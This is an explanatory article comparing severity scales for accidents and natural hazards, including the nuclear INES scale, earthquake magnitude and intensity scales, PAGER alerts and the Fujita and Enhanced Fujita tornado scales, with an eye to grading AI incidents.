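# Severity scales for accidents and natural hazards, and what they offer for grading AI incidents

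## What a severity scale is, and how the nuclear scale works

A severity scale is a rule for assigning a level or number to an event, a condition or a forecast according to how bad it is. Seismologists have such scales for earthquakes, meteorologists for hurricanes and tornadoes, regulators for nuclear and chemical accidents, doctors for the side effects of drugs, and software engineers for security flaws. A scale lets someone who knows little about reactors or winds compare a new event with earlier ones. People who record the failures and harms of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now need to grade severity too, but they have far less practice. The established scales differ in whether they rate an event or its effects, whether they count harm that nearly happened, whether they produce a level or a continuous number, how they combine deaths with financial losses or pollution, and who decides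 the rating.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 shows how much those choices matter. Judged by harm to people, it was a small event. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the roughly 2 million people around the plant received an average extra radiation dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Studies found no detectable health effects.

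The accident was enormous, judged by the damage inside the reactor. At least 45% of the core, some 62 tonnes, melted (Rubin and Beckjord, 1994, *Three Mile Island*), and about 19 tonnes of molten material ran down to the bottom of the steel vessel that holds the core. It is harder to say how close the accident came to being worse. Cooling water reached the debris before the vessel could fail, but the inner surface of the steel had reached 1,075 to 1,100 °C in one spot about a metre across. When the NRC proposed an international study of the vessel in 1987, nobody yet had figures for how much more it could have withstood.

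Even the extent of the damage took years to establish. Rubin and Beckjord cite an engineering magazine that described the fuel damage as minimal in October 1979, an error that took four years to come to light.

### Severity, probability, risk and urgency

The Society for Risk Analysis (2018), a professional body, defines severity in its glossary as "the magnitude of the damage, harm, etc." This definition does not include how likely the harm was. Likelihood is part of risk, which Electropedia's entry *risk* (2013), part of an international vocabulary for electrical standards, defines as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

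Two dangers can therefore have the same expected loss, a common measure of risk, but differ greatly in severity. A one-in-ten chance of one death and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths, but the second event would kill a hundred times as many people if it happened. The Society for Risk Analysis lists expected loss among several measures of risk and cautions that none of them is risk itself.

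Grading an event that has already happened still involves probability if the scale counts potential harm, meaning harm that could plausibly have occurred or still could. For example, rating Three Mile Island by how close the reactor vessel came to failing requires a judgement about likelihood, even if the result is called "severity".

Urgency, meaning how soon somebody must act, is also separate. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a technical standard for public warnings, requires the sender of an alert to code urgency, severity and certainty in three different fields. A flood that has already passed can be "Extreme" in severity, "Observed" in certainty and "Past" in urgency, because nobody needs to respond any more. The severity field still partly reflects likelihood, since the standard reserves "Severe" for a significant threat to life or property and "Moderate" for a possible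 one.

### The levels and criteria of INES

Nuclear regulators have a scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), that handles all three possible answers about Three Mile Island. Its rules appear in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) manual *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). The scale's purpose is to tell the public and the media, quickly and consistently, how much an event matters for safety.

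INES has seven levels, plus a Level 0 for events without safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents (anomaly, incident and serious incident), and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents (accident with local consequences, accident with wider consequences, serious accident and major accident). A single death from radiation is enough for Level 4. Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 and Chernobyl Level 7.

INES covers only radiological harm, so it does not apply if a worker at a nuclear plant dies in a fall. It also excludes military activities, malicious acts and the effects of medical exposure on patients.

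Raters consider each event under up to three headings, one of which is its impact on people and the environment. For smaller events, this depends on the doses people received and how many people received them. For large releases, the IAEA instead uses the quantity of radioactive material that escaped, because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low even after a very serious accident, and a scale based only on doses would then understate the accident. In one worked example in the manual, police evacuate everyone within 2 km of a damaged plant and nobody receives more than 1 millisievert (100 millirem), but the event is still rated Level 4.

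Another heading covers radiological barriers and controls on the site, and applies only to major facilities. It is meant for events like Three Mile Island, where the inner barriers fail but the outer ones hold. An accident reaches Level 4 under this heading if more than about 0.1% of the radioactive contents of a power reactor's core escape from the fuel assemblies, and Level 5 if more than a few per cent of the fuel melts, whether or not anything leaves the building.

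The remaining heading is defence in depth, the engineering practice of using several safety provisions so that one failure does not lead to harm. INES uses it to rate near misses and other events in which safety provisions failed without actual consequences. Raters consider the worst outcome that could have occurred and how many provisions remained. They can add a level if the event exposes a poor safety culture or a fault that disabled several provisions at once. The IAEA caps these ratings at Level 3, or lower for less dangerous activities. For example, the theft of a radioactive source in the most dangerous category is rated Level 3 while the source is missing, but the theft of a much weaker source is rated Level 1.

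The final rating is the highest level an event reaches under any heading, which is called the maximum rule. One worked example in the manual closely resembles Three Mile Island, though it names no plant and the IAEA notes that it slightly altered the details of its examples. The doses in this example are too low for Level 2, and defence in depth could give no more than Level 3. The event is rated Level 5 only because more than 10% of the fuel has melted.

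A rating can therefore be only as good as what people know about the damage. If INES had existed in October 1979, raters would probably have chosen Level 4 under the barriers heading, because the prevailing belief was that the fuel was barely damaged. The IAEA allows for this with provisional ratings, which raters issue early and revise as facts come in, although it is unlikely to have had a delay of several years in mind.

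### The tenfold step

Each INES level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. For large releases, the IAEA converts every escaped substance into an equivalent amount of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope typical of reactor accidents, and suggests boundaries in terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. The boundary is about 500 terabecquerels between Levels 4 and 5, about 5,000 between Levels 5 and 6, and about 50,000 between Levels 6 and 7.

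The rating also rises with the number of people affected. An event is at least Level 2 if one member of the public receives a dose above 10 millisieverts, Level 3 if ten people do, and Level 4 if a hundred do. For deaths and radiation injuries, the rating rises one level when there are more than three people affected and another level when there are more than thirty.

The tenfold steps end at Level 7, the highest level on INES, so a release that just qualifies as a major accident gets the same rating as one a hundred times larger. One of the manual's examples, a reactor explosion followed by a graphite fire, releases the equivalent of 5.4 million terabecquerels. That is more than a hundred times the threshold for Level 7, and it would be a Level 9 if the tenfold steps continued.

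### Who rates, and for what use

Countries voluntarily rate events on their own territory. According to the IAEA's web page *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, almost 80 member states have an officially designated INES officer. The agency encourages them to share events rated Level 2 or above, along with lesser events that attract international interest.

The IAEA also rules out using INES levels to trigger an emergency response, so the scale does not measure urgency. It rules out using them to compare the safety of plants or countries as well, because countries differ in how they report minor events, and serious ones are too rare to support meaningful statistics.

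### What the numbers on a scale mean

There is a further reason for caution, which lies in the arithmetic. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the operations that make sense on them. The types that matter for severity are these:

- An ordinal scale gives an order and nothing more. On the hardness scale for minerals, diamond (10) scratches corundum (9) and corundum scratches topaz (8), but the gap between diamond and corundum is much the larger of the two.
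- On an interval scale equal differences mean equal amounts, while the zero is a convention. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, yet 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.
- A ratio scale has a true zero, so that multiples make sense. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one.
- A logarithmic scale turns multiplication into addition. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, and an increase of 20 means a hundred times.

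Stevens held that averages of ordinal levels mislead to the extent that the gaps between the levels are unequal, but he conceded that researchers who average them anyway often get fruitful results. Statisticians have disputed his scheme since he proposed it, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its modern users ignore those criticisms. Still, his warning is important for severity scales. The levels of seven Level 1 events on INES add up to 7, the same as the level of the Chernobyl accident alone. If each level is ten times as severe as the one below it, it would take a million Level 1 events to match a single Level 7 event.

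The IAEA calls INES a logarithmic scale, which is fair for large releases, but the scale as a whole is not the logarithm of any single quantity. Four deaths from radiation, a release of 1,000 terabecquerels, and a melted core that injures nobody are all Level 5 events. The designers reasonably judged these to be equally bad, but no measurement could confirm it. It is safer to treat INES levels as ordinal, meaning that a Level 5 event is worse than a Level 4, and to use the factor of ten between levels only as a rough guide.

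### The scales side by side

Other fields have made these choices differently. In the table, a proxy is a quantity raters use because it is easier to observe than the one that matters, and a profile is a set of ratings that are not combined into one. Few of the scales rate only harm that occurred.

| Scale | What it rates | Actual or potential harm | Levels or number | Combining rule | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
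| INES | Safety significance of a radiation event | Both; potential harm alone reaches Level 3 at most | Levels 0–7 | Maximum rule across three headings | Country where the event occurs |
| Moment magnitude | Physical size of an earthquake | Neither | Continuous, logarithmic | None; one quantity | Seismological agencies |
| Modified Mercalli intensity | Effects of an earthquake at one place | Actual | Levels I–XII | Best-fitting description | Seismological agencies, from surveys and public reports |
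| Enhanced Fujita scale | Tornado wind speed | Actual damage, as a proxy for wind | Levels EF0–EF5 | Highest supported estimate along the path | In the US, National Weather Service survey teams |
| Saffir–Simpson scale | Sustained wind speed of a hurricane | Potential, with wind as the proxy | Categories 1–5 | None; one quantity | US National Hurricane Center |
| Torino scale | Possible asteroid or comet impact | Potential | Levels 0–10 | Chart of impact probability against energy | NASA and European Space Agency monitoring centres |
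| Palermo scale | Possible asteroid or comet impact | Potential | Continuous, logarithmic | Impact probability relative to the background risk | NASA and European Space Agency monitoring centres |
| Aviation occurrence classes | Event in the operation of an aircraft | Actual for accidents, mainly potential for incidents | Accident, serious incident, incident | Any one criterion is enough | National investigation authorities |
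| Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events | Adverse event in a patient under treatment | Actual | Grades 1–5 | Separate grade for each adverse event | Clinicians and trial investigators |
| Seriousness criteria for drug reactions | Outcome of an adverse event | Mainly actual | Yes or no | Any one criterion is enough | Investigators and drug companies |
| NCC MERP Index | Medication error | Both | Categories A–I | One ladder, from a potential error to death | Staff who report or review the error |
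| European Scale of Industrial Accidents | Chemical release and its consequences | Mainly actual | Levels 1–6 | Maximum rule | National authorities |
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System | Software vulnerability | Potential | Number from 0 to 10 | Published scoring method | Software vendors, vulnerability databases, researchers |
| Common Alerting Protocol severity code | Threat in a public warning | Mainly potential | Minor, Moderate, Severe, Extreme | None; a profile with urgency and certainty | Sender of the alert |

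## Rating the event or its effects: earthquake magnitude and intensity

INES mixes two kinds of rating. An event rating grades the physical or technical size of what happened, regardless of who was affected. One example is a rating based on how many terabecquerels escaped from a reactor. An effects rating grades what the event did to people, property or the environment, for example by counting deaths and radiation doses. Seismologists use separate scales for the two. They give each earthquake one magnitude, which describes the source, and many intensities, each of which describes the shaking at one place.

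### Magnitude

The seismologist Charles Richter introduced magnitude in 1935. *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*, from the US Geological Survey (USGS), describes his method. Richter measured the largest swing on a seismograph's recording, adjusted it for the distance to the earthquake, and took the logarithm, so a swing ten times as large at the same distance adds one unit. His original definition applied only to Californian earthquakes within 600 km of one type of seismograph.

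Richter's method saturates for large earthquakes, meaning that from around magnitude 7 upwards it gives similar readings for earthquakes of very different sizes. Richter's instrument responded mainly to fast vibrations. Giant earthquakes put much of their extra energy into slow ones, as the geophysicist Emile Okal explains in Lovett's *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*. A longer fault also takes longer to slip, so the fast shaking lasts longer and covers more ground without becoming much stronger at any one moment.

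The saturation of Richter's scale differs from the ceiling on INES. The IAEA could readily add a Level 8 to INES, since it already has the figures for the largest releases. Richter's scale has no top level, and seismologists could fix its saturation only by measuring a different quantity.

Seismologists now measure the seismic moment, M₀, which is the rigidity of the rock multiplied by the area of fault that slipped and by the average distance it slipped. They convert this to moment magnitude, Mw, with M₀ in newton metres:

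Mw = (2/3)(log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1)

The constants make the result roughly match Richter's numbers in the range where both methods work. For the Chilean earthquake of February 2010, USGS's *M8.8 Maule Earthquake of February 27, 2010* (2017) models a rupture about 450 km long and 160 km wide, with a moment of 2.5 × 10²² newton metres. The logarithm of that moment is 22.4, and subtracting 9.1 and then multiplying by two-thirds gives about 8.9. The official magnitude, from a separate analysis of the recordings, is 8.8.

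The formula also explains why one unit of magnitude means about 32 times the energy. Rearranged, it becomes log₁₀ M₀ = 1.5 Mw + 9.1, so an extra unit of Mw multiplies the moment by 10^1.5, or about 31.6. The energy that an earthquake radiates rises roughly in proportion to its moment, so it grows by about the same factor per unit, and by about 1,000 for two units. The proportion is only approximate because moment and radiated energy are different properties. Another approximation that USGS offers, log E = 5.24 + 1.44 Mw, gives a factor of about 28 per unit.

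The moment magnitude scale has no upper limit, but in practice the size of the Earth's faults limits how large an earthquake can be. USGS calculates that a magnitude 10 earthquake would need a fault about 14,000 km long to slip by an average of 30 metres.

### Intensity

American seismologists grade intensity on the Modified Mercalli scale, which Harry Wood and Frank Neumann drew up in 1931. It has twelve levels, written in Roman numerals. The low levels depend on what people noticed, such as whether the shaking woke them, and the high levels depend on damage to buildings. USGS's *The Modified Mercalli Intensity Scale* describes it as "an arbitrary ranking based on observed effects" and says it has no mathematical basis.

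Much of the evidence now comes from the public. USGS has collected more than 6 million reports through a web questionnaire, "Did You Feel It?". In *Developing and Implementing an International Macroseismic Scale (IMS) for Earthquake Engineering*, Wald, Goded and colleagues (2024) consider these reports reliable up to about level VII, because assigning higher levels requires judging how a damaged building was constructed, which few members of the public can do. Wald and colleagues also call the Modified Mercalli scale inferior to its European counterpart. The Modified Mercalli description of level VIII, for instance, includes "great" damage in "poorly built structures" without defining either term or specifying how many buildings must be damaged.

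The European scale, EMS-98, deals with this by treating buildings as crude instruments that need calibration. Grünthal (1998), in *European Macroseismic Scale 1998*, sets out three sets of definitions:

- Vulnerability classes run from A to F. A typical adobe house is in class A, a typical brick building in B, and ordinary reinforced concrete in C. Classes D to F are for increasingly earthquake-resistant structures. Surveyors start from the type of building and adjust for workmanship, state of repair and shape.
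- Damage grades run from 1 (hairline cracks) to 5 (total or near-total collapse).
- Quantities are "few", "many" and "most". The boundaries are deliberately blurred, but ICGC's *European Macroseismic Scale 1998 (EMS-98)*, from Catalonia's geological institute, puts them at about 15% and 55%.

Suppose that many buildings in a town have grade 4 damage, which in a masonry building means serious failure of the walls. This damage points to intensity VIII if the buildings belong to class A, IX for class B, X for class C and XI for class D. Without the correction for vulnerability, a surveyor could overestimate how violently a town of weak houses shook.

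The correction applies to buildings but not to the ground. Soft soil can amplify shaking, but Grünthal forbids surveyors to lower an intensity to account for this, because the people there experienced the stronger shaking.

EMS-98 can saturate too. If every house in a village belongs to class A and nearly all have collapsed, surveyors cannot distinguish intensity X from XI or XII, because stronger shaking would have caused little more damage.

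Intensity is therefore only partly a rating of effects. Surveyors use the effects they observe to work out how strongly the ground shook, so two towns with the same EMS-98 intensity can have very different numbers of ruined homes. Meteorologists take this kind of inference further when they estimate a tornado's wind speed from wreckage.

The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) has cut the link to observed effects altogether. Its scale runs from 0 to 7, with levels 5 and 6 each split into "lower" and "upper". Since 1996, instruments have calculated the level from the formula in JMA (1996):

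I = 2 log₁₀(a₀) + 0.94

Here a₀ is the acceleration, in centimetres per second squared, that the filtered shaking reaches or exceeds for a total of 0.3 seconds, so a single brief spike does not determine I. Level 7 begins at I = 6.5, where a₀ is about 600 centimetres per second squared, or roughly 60% of gravitational acceleration.

JMA still publishes descriptions of what people may see at each level, but does not use them to assign the rating. It warns that places with equal intensity will not necessarily suffer equal damage. At level 7, a wooden house with high earthquake resistance may lean in some cases, while one with low resistance may well collapse. The Japanese method is fast and does not depend on a surveyor's judgement. However, it works only where there is a meter, so it cannot grade an earthquake from 1700, whereas EMS-98 can if someone recorded the damage.

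### Haiti and Chile in 2010

Two earthquakes struck Haiti and Chile within seven weeks of each other, and the choice of rating determines which was worse.

| | Haiti, 12 January 2010 | Chile, 27 February 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Moment magnitude | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Depth | 13 km | 23 km |
| Highest estimated intensity | IX | VIII |
| People at intensity IX | 2.4 million | 0 |
| People at intensity VIII | 0.7 million | 5.5 million |
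| People at intensity VII | 0.5 million | 7.4 million |
| Deaths | 222,570 (disputed) | 562 |
| Economic loss | $7.8 billion | $30 billion |

The first three rows come from the USGS event pages *M 7.0* and *M 8.8*. The numbers of people come from Wald, Hayes and Marano's *The 02/27/2010 Mw8.8 Chile Earthquake Educational Slides*. *Haiti*, a page on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, gives the Haitian government's estimate of deaths and the loss. Chile's death toll comes from Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath*, and its loss from PropertyCasualty360's *A Look at Earthquake Risks* (2011).

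Chile's earthquake was 1.8 magnitude units larger than Haiti's, which means it released about 500 times (10^2.7) as much energy. Wald, Hayes and Marano multiply each fault's area by its average slip and get a result for Chile about 470 times Haiti's, which they round to 500.

Most of that energy did not make the shaking in Chilean cities stronger. The fault lay largely offshore, and even the closest cities were about 25 km from the part that slipped, whereas Haiti's fault was shallow and close to Port-au-Prince. The shaking in Chile covered a larger area and lasted longer than in Haiti, but it was less violent on average.

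Intensity explains only part of the difference in deaths. About 5.5 million people in Chile experienced level VIII or above, compared with 3.1 million in Haiti, yet Haiti's official toll was almost 400 times as high. The time of day should if anything have made Haiti's earthquake less deadly, since it struck shortly before 5 p.m., when many people were outdoors, while Chile's struck at 3:34 a.m. Differences in buildings explain much of the rest. An engineer quoted by Lovett considers Chile's building codes comparable to California's, while Haiti's were absent or badly enforced.

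The intensities are uncertain. According to USGS, no instrument is known to have recorded the Haitian shaking near its source. Two days after the earthquake, USAID (2010), the US government's aid agency, printed an estimate that about 2.6 million people had experienced shaking at level IX or above. An earlier version, which USAID had also printed, put the figure at about 850,000. For Chile, the Center for Engineering Strong Motion Data lists an intensity of IX at Concepción, one level above the maximum on USGS's event page. It is therefore unclear whether Haiti's highest intensity exceeded Chile's.

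Haiti's death toll is much more uncertain than either magnitude. *Uncovering the 2010 Haiti earthquake death toll* (Daniell, Khazai and Wenzel, 2013) traces how the official figure grew. It was 65,000 to 75,000 after the first week and 111,481 by 21 January. On 6 February it jumped to 212,069, and in the same report the number of injured rose by the same amount, about 100,000. A year after the earthquake, the prime minister gave a total of 316,000 dead and missing.

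Daniell and colleagues compared these figures with burial records, surveys of building damage and assumptions about how many people were indoors, and estimated about 137,000 deaths. KFF Health News' *USAID Report Questions Haitian Quake Death Toll* describes a draft report for USAID that gave a still lower estimate of 46,000 to 85,000. KFF Health News' *Flaws Identified In U.S. Haiti Quake Death Toll Report, USAID Official Says* covers a USAID official's later objection that the draft's sample was not representative and left out badly damaged rural areas. The estimate of 137,000 seems the most defensible because it draws on several kinds of evidence, although it depends on assumptions about occupancy.

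The dispute hardly affects the comparison with Chile, since even 46,000 deaths would be about 80 times Chile's toll. The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of seven, so on a scale with tenfold steps the dispute would shift the rating by at most one level. A scale that reported deaths to three significant figures would imply more precision than the estimates had.

Ranking the two earthquakes by financial loss reverses the order again. Chile lost almost four times as much as Haiti, partly because it had more valuable property to lose. A rating based on effects therefore has to specify which kind of harm it measures.

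### PAGER alerts

Governments have to decide whether to send help long before the deaths from an earthquake have been counted. *PAGER* (USGS, 2010) explains that USGS used to rely on the experience and intuition of its on-duty seismologists. It now has an automated system, Prompt Assessment of Global Earthquakes for Response (PAGER), which estimates losses. This is a third kind of rating, after magnitude and intensity.

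PAGER first maps the likely shaking and counts how many people live at each level of intensity. To estimate deaths, it multiplies each count by the country's fatality rate at that intensity, which is based on past earthquakes, and adds up the results. The rates reflect the quality of a country's buildings, so the same shaking produces a higher estimate in Haiti than in Chile. PAGER estimates economic losses with a similar calculation. The thresholds below are from USGS's *LossPAGER Product Documentation*.

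| Alert | Estimated deaths | Estimated economic loss | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | Under $1 million | None |
| Yellow | 1–99 | $1 million to $100 million | Local or regional |
| Orange | 100–999 | $100 million to $1 billion | National |
| Red | 1,000 or more | Over $1 billion | International |

The overall alert is the higher of the two alerts, which is the maximum rule again. *Earthquake impact scale* derived the thresholds from past earthquakes and the response each one received. Even so, the thresholds in the two columns correspond to $1 million per death, and USGS's *PAGER FAQ* addresses whether the agency is putting a value on human life.

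USGS's *M 8.8, Offshore Maule, Chile* (2010) shows PAGER's assessment 3 hours and 10 minutes after the earthquake, which was orange for deaths and red for economic losses. Both ratings turned out to be right, but partly by luck, because PAGER leaves out tsunamis and landslides, and this earthquake caused a deadly tsunami.

From September 2010 to December 2025 the system issued 10,513 alerts, of which 10,063 were green, 333 yellow, 72 orange and 45 red. USGS puts its accuracy at 95%, mainly in separating harmless earthquakes from consequential ones. But about 96% of the alerts were green, so a system that issued only green alerts might score about as well. A better test would measure how often the orange and red alerts were right and how many disasters first received a green alert.

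### Reading one rating as another

Magnitude is the right rating for comparing earthquakes as physical events, wherever they strike. It does not measure harm, and using it to decide where to send rescue teams first would put Chile ahead of Haiti, where more people died. Inferring an earthquake's size from its death toll is also a mistake. It would rank Haiti's earthquake as the larger and make the faults beneath well-built cities look safer than they are.

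Intensity is more useful than magnitude for deciding where to look for damage and how strong new buildings should be. Lenders also use it. Wald and colleagues describe disaster loans in six Latin American and Caribbean countries that lenders can typically pay out once intensity VI or higher affects at least 2% of the population in the covered area. However, intensity doesn't account for how many people live in a place, and a single figure for a whole earthquake describes its effects in only one area. Grünthal calls it improper to say that "the intensity of the earthquake was 8" without naming a place, but accepts giving the highest intensity observed.

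A PAGER alert is useful in the first hours after an earthquake, when responders are deciding whether to send help or wait. It is a poor historical record because it remains an estimate and because red covers every disaster above its thresholds. An earthquake that kills 1,000 people receives the same colour as one that kills 200,000.

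## Inferring the event from its damage: tornado ratings

A tornado rating is meant to be an event rating, like an earthquake's magnitude, that gives the highest wind speed the tornado reached. Seismologists have instrument readings for every large earthquake, but meteorologists almost never have a measurement of a tornado's wind near the ground, even though the United States records more than a thousand tornadoes a year. Survey teams therefore estimate the wind speed from the damage.

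### Fujita's scale of 1971

Ted Fujita, a meteorologist at the University of Chicago, started from wind speeds and added the damage afterwards. Lyza, Brooks and Krocak (2025), in *Where Have the EF5s Gone?*, describe how he divided the range from hurricane force to the speed of sound into twelve unequal steps, using the formula

v = 6.302 × (F + 2)^1.5

Here F is the level and v is the wind speed, in metres per second, at which that level begins. F5 begins at about 117 metres per second, or 261 miles per hour (mph). Engineering studies of the time suggested that winds of 350 mph or less could explain all tornado damage, so Fujita used only the first five steps and put an F0 below them. He also suspected that winds above the F5 range would leave damage that looked just like F5 damage.

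Fujita described the typical damage at each level, such as whole frame houses lifted off their foundations at F5. He had little evidence linking these descriptions to the wind speeds, and engineers later found that the speeds for the upper levels were far too high. One study of the F5 tornado at Jarrell, Texas, in 1997 concluded that F3 winds could have done the damage. Another attributed the structural failures in the F5 tornado at Moore, Oklahoma, in 1999 to F2 winds.

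Poor construction was part of the reason. In 2002 the National Weather Service raised a tornado at La Plata, Maryland, from F4 to F5, then lowered it again after a structural engineer found serious flaws in all the buildings the F5 rating was based on. Many were houses weakly attached to their foundations, or not attached at all.

### Rating a house on the Enhanced Fujita scale

Since February 2007 the Weather Service has used a revised version, the Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale, based on Texas Tech University's *A Recommendation for an Enhanced Fujita Scale (EF-Scale)* (2004). The project lacked the resources to calculate or simulate the wind needed for each kind of damage, so it asked six experts to estimate it. Over three rounds, the experts gave estimates, saw the pooled results and revised their answers. The wind speeds in the proposal are the averages of their estimates.

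A survey team applies the scale in five steps:

1. Choose the damage indicator, meaning the type of object. There are 28, including houses, barns, motels, schools, power-line towers and two kinds of tree.
2. Choose the degree of damage. A house has ten degrees, from the first visible damage to total destruction.
3. Read off the expected wind speed and its bounds. If large sections of the roof have gone but most walls still stand, the expected speed is 122 mph, with bounds of 104 and 142.
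4. Adjust for construction quality, within those bounds. Rotten wood or too few nails where the roof meets the walls suggest a lower speed, and metal hurricane clips suggest a higher one.
5. Find the EF level that contains the adjusted speed, then repeat for other objects along the path. The tornado's rating should represent the strongest wind that the evidence supports.

The table gives both scales as three-second gusts in mph.

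| Level | Fujita scale | Enhanced Fujita scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45–78 | 65–85 |
| 1 | 79–117 | 86–110 |
| 2 | 118–161 | 111–135 |
| 3 | 162–209 | 136–165 |
| 4 | 210–261 | 166–200 |
| 5 | 262–317 | Over 200 |

One house near El Reno, Oklahoma, shows how much the fourth step matters. A tornado on 31 May 2013 brought down all its walls. In Texas Tech's table, total destruction of a house has an expected wind speed of 170 mph, with bounds of 142 and 198, which makes the house a candidate for EF4. But Marshall, Burgess and colleagues report in *Ground-based damage survey and radar analysis of the El Reno, Oklahoma Tornado* that the anchor bolts around the concrete slab had no nuts or washers, so nothing secured the walls to the foundation. A weaker wind could have flattened it, and the surveyors rated the damage EF3.

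The correction serves the same purpose as the vulnerability classes in earthquake surveys, but it can depend on a detail as small as a missing nut.

The users Texas Tech consulted did not want a single building to decide a tornado's rating. However, *Tornado Intensity Estimated from Damage Path Dimensions* reports that the historical record lists each tornado by the highest damage category found. This is the maximum rule again, applied along a path that may be many miles long.

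The same users insisted on preserving the old records. Six Weather Service staff therefore rated every degree of damage on Fujita's original scale, and Texas Tech fitted a line to the two sets of wind speeds:

EF speed = 0.6246 × Fujita speed + 36.4

This line converts Fujita's F5 threshold of 262 mph to 200 mph. A tornado rated F3 on the old scale becomes an EF3, with a lower wind speed estimate.

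### Tornadoes over open fields

A tornado that crosses empty land leaves surveyors little to rate. The El Reno tornado was 2.6 miles wide, the widest known, and mostly crossed sparsely populated country. The National Weather Service reports that a mobile research radar measured winds of at least 295 mph very close to the ground. Marshall and colleagues report that survey teams rated 257 damage indicators, none above EF3. The indicators clustered near the end of the path. Where the radar had recorded the most extreme winds, there were no buildings, only scoured gravel and swaths of flattened wheat, some just a metre wide.

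Those winds occurred in small vortices inside the tornado, and the most intense ones missed every structure. One vortex hit a car and killed three storm researchers, but cars are not among the 28 indicators.

The rating changed twice. According to National Geographic, the survey team unanimously chose EF3. On 4 June the local Weather Service office raised the rating to EF5 because of the radar data (statement in MPR News' *Tornado History*, 2013). By early September the agency had returned to EF3, saying its policy was to rate tornadoes from ground surveys (Claims Journal, *NWS Officially Rates Oklahoma Tornado EF3, Not EF5*, 2013). It still used the radar data to establish the tornado's record width.

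The policy had not always excluded radar data. Another tornado near El Reno, in May 2011, has an EF5 rating based on radar data and damage to an oil rig. Lyza and colleagues note that the agency's guidance now explicitly forbids using mobile radar data in a final rating.

*Supercell tornadoes are much stronger and wider than damage-based ratings indicate* (Wurman, Kosiba and colleagues, 2021) measured how common such discrepancies are. Between 1995 and 2006, truck-mounted radars mapped the winds of 120 tornadoes on the Great Plains. These radars detect only motion towards or away from them, so the researchers added an allowance for the part of each tornado's forward movement that the radar missed. They could match 82 of the tornadoes to official ratings.

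On average, the radar winds were 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) faster than the official ratings implied, a difference of about 1.5 levels. In one Nebraska tornado, the radar data indicated winds of about 183 mph, enough for EF4, but the official rating was 0. Some tornadoes were rated 0 by default because nobody formally surveyed the damage. That explains only part of the difference, which was still 1.2 levels among the 45 tornadoes officially rated 1 or higher.

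About a fifth of the 120 tornadoes in the study had winds capable of EF4 or EF5 damage. The fairer comparison is with official ratings for the 82 matched tornadoes, 7% of which were rated 4 or 5. Only 1% of all officially rated tornadoes in the same region and season were rated that high, but the researchers chased the most promising storms, so their sample was not typical.

The true underestimate may be smaller for other reasons too. Radar can pick up gusts that last less than a second, while the EF scale uses three-second gusts. All the official ratings also predate the EF scale, and Wurman and colleagues converted them to EF wind speeds. Fujita's original speeds would have narrowed the difference for tornadoes rated 2 or above. However, the radars often missed a tornado's peak between scans, which could make the true underestimate larger. Wurman and colleagues expect a smaller underestimate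 in the south-eastern United States, where there are more buildings to hit.

Empty land cannot fully explain why EF ratings fall below radar measurements. At El Reno, Marshall and colleagues generally found radar speeds 10 to 30% above the EF values. They also found destroyed outbuildings next to houses with less severe damage, which suggests that the wind speeds experts assigned to damage are inconsistent between the two kinds of building. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *How fast are the fastest winds on Earth?* describes a later comparison that could include the south-east because it used measurements from the national weather radar network, taken at or below 500 feet. The results indicate that the EF scale probably understates the winds of strong tornadoes regardless of what they hit.

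This is compatible with the engineers' finding that Fujita's speeds were too high, because the engineers estimate the wind speed sufficient to destroy a house, while radar measures the wind speed that occurred. A 250 mph wind may leave much the same debris as a 170 mph wind. If surveyors have not missed a flaw in the construction, damage gives roughly a minimum wind speed, so an EF3 rating from open country is best read as "at least EF3".

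### The missing EF5s, 2013 to 2025

After a tornado struck Moore, Oklahoma, on 20 May 2013, twelve years passed before the Weather Service rated another tornado EF5. The gap probably doesn't mean that every tornado in that period was too weak for the rating. Lyza and colleagues found that 44% of the years from 1880 to 2013 had at least one top-rated tornado. If each year is independent of the others, the chance of ten consecutive years without one is 0.3%. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *Where Have All the EF5 Tornadoes Gone?* quotes Lyza as saying that the gap is "highly unlikely to be rooted in natural causes".

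The 0.3% figure overstates how unusual the gap is. It is the chance that one decade chosen in advance would have no EF5s, but people noticed this decade because it had none. On the same assumptions, the chance of a gap of at least ten years somewhere between 1880 and 2023 is about one in six, so statistics alone do not rule out luck.

The evidence about rating practice is stronger. On Fujita's scale, a well-built house swept off its foundation meant F5. On the EF scale now in use, the expected wind speed for that damage is 200 mph, and EF5 begins at 201. The 1 mph gap comes from rounding. The fitted line started EF5 at 200 mph, but the designers rounded the top of each level to a multiple of five, which made 200 the top of EF4. Strictly applied, the scale now allows an EF5 rating based on a destroyed house only if the house was built better than the building code requires.

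Only four of the 28 indicators have a degree of damage with an expected wind speed in the EF5 range: large shopping malls, mid-rise buildings, high-rise buildings, and institutional buildings such as hospitals. A tornado that destroys only barns and trees cannot be rated EF5, however strong it is, much as the highest earthquake intensities cannot be identified in a village of weak houses.

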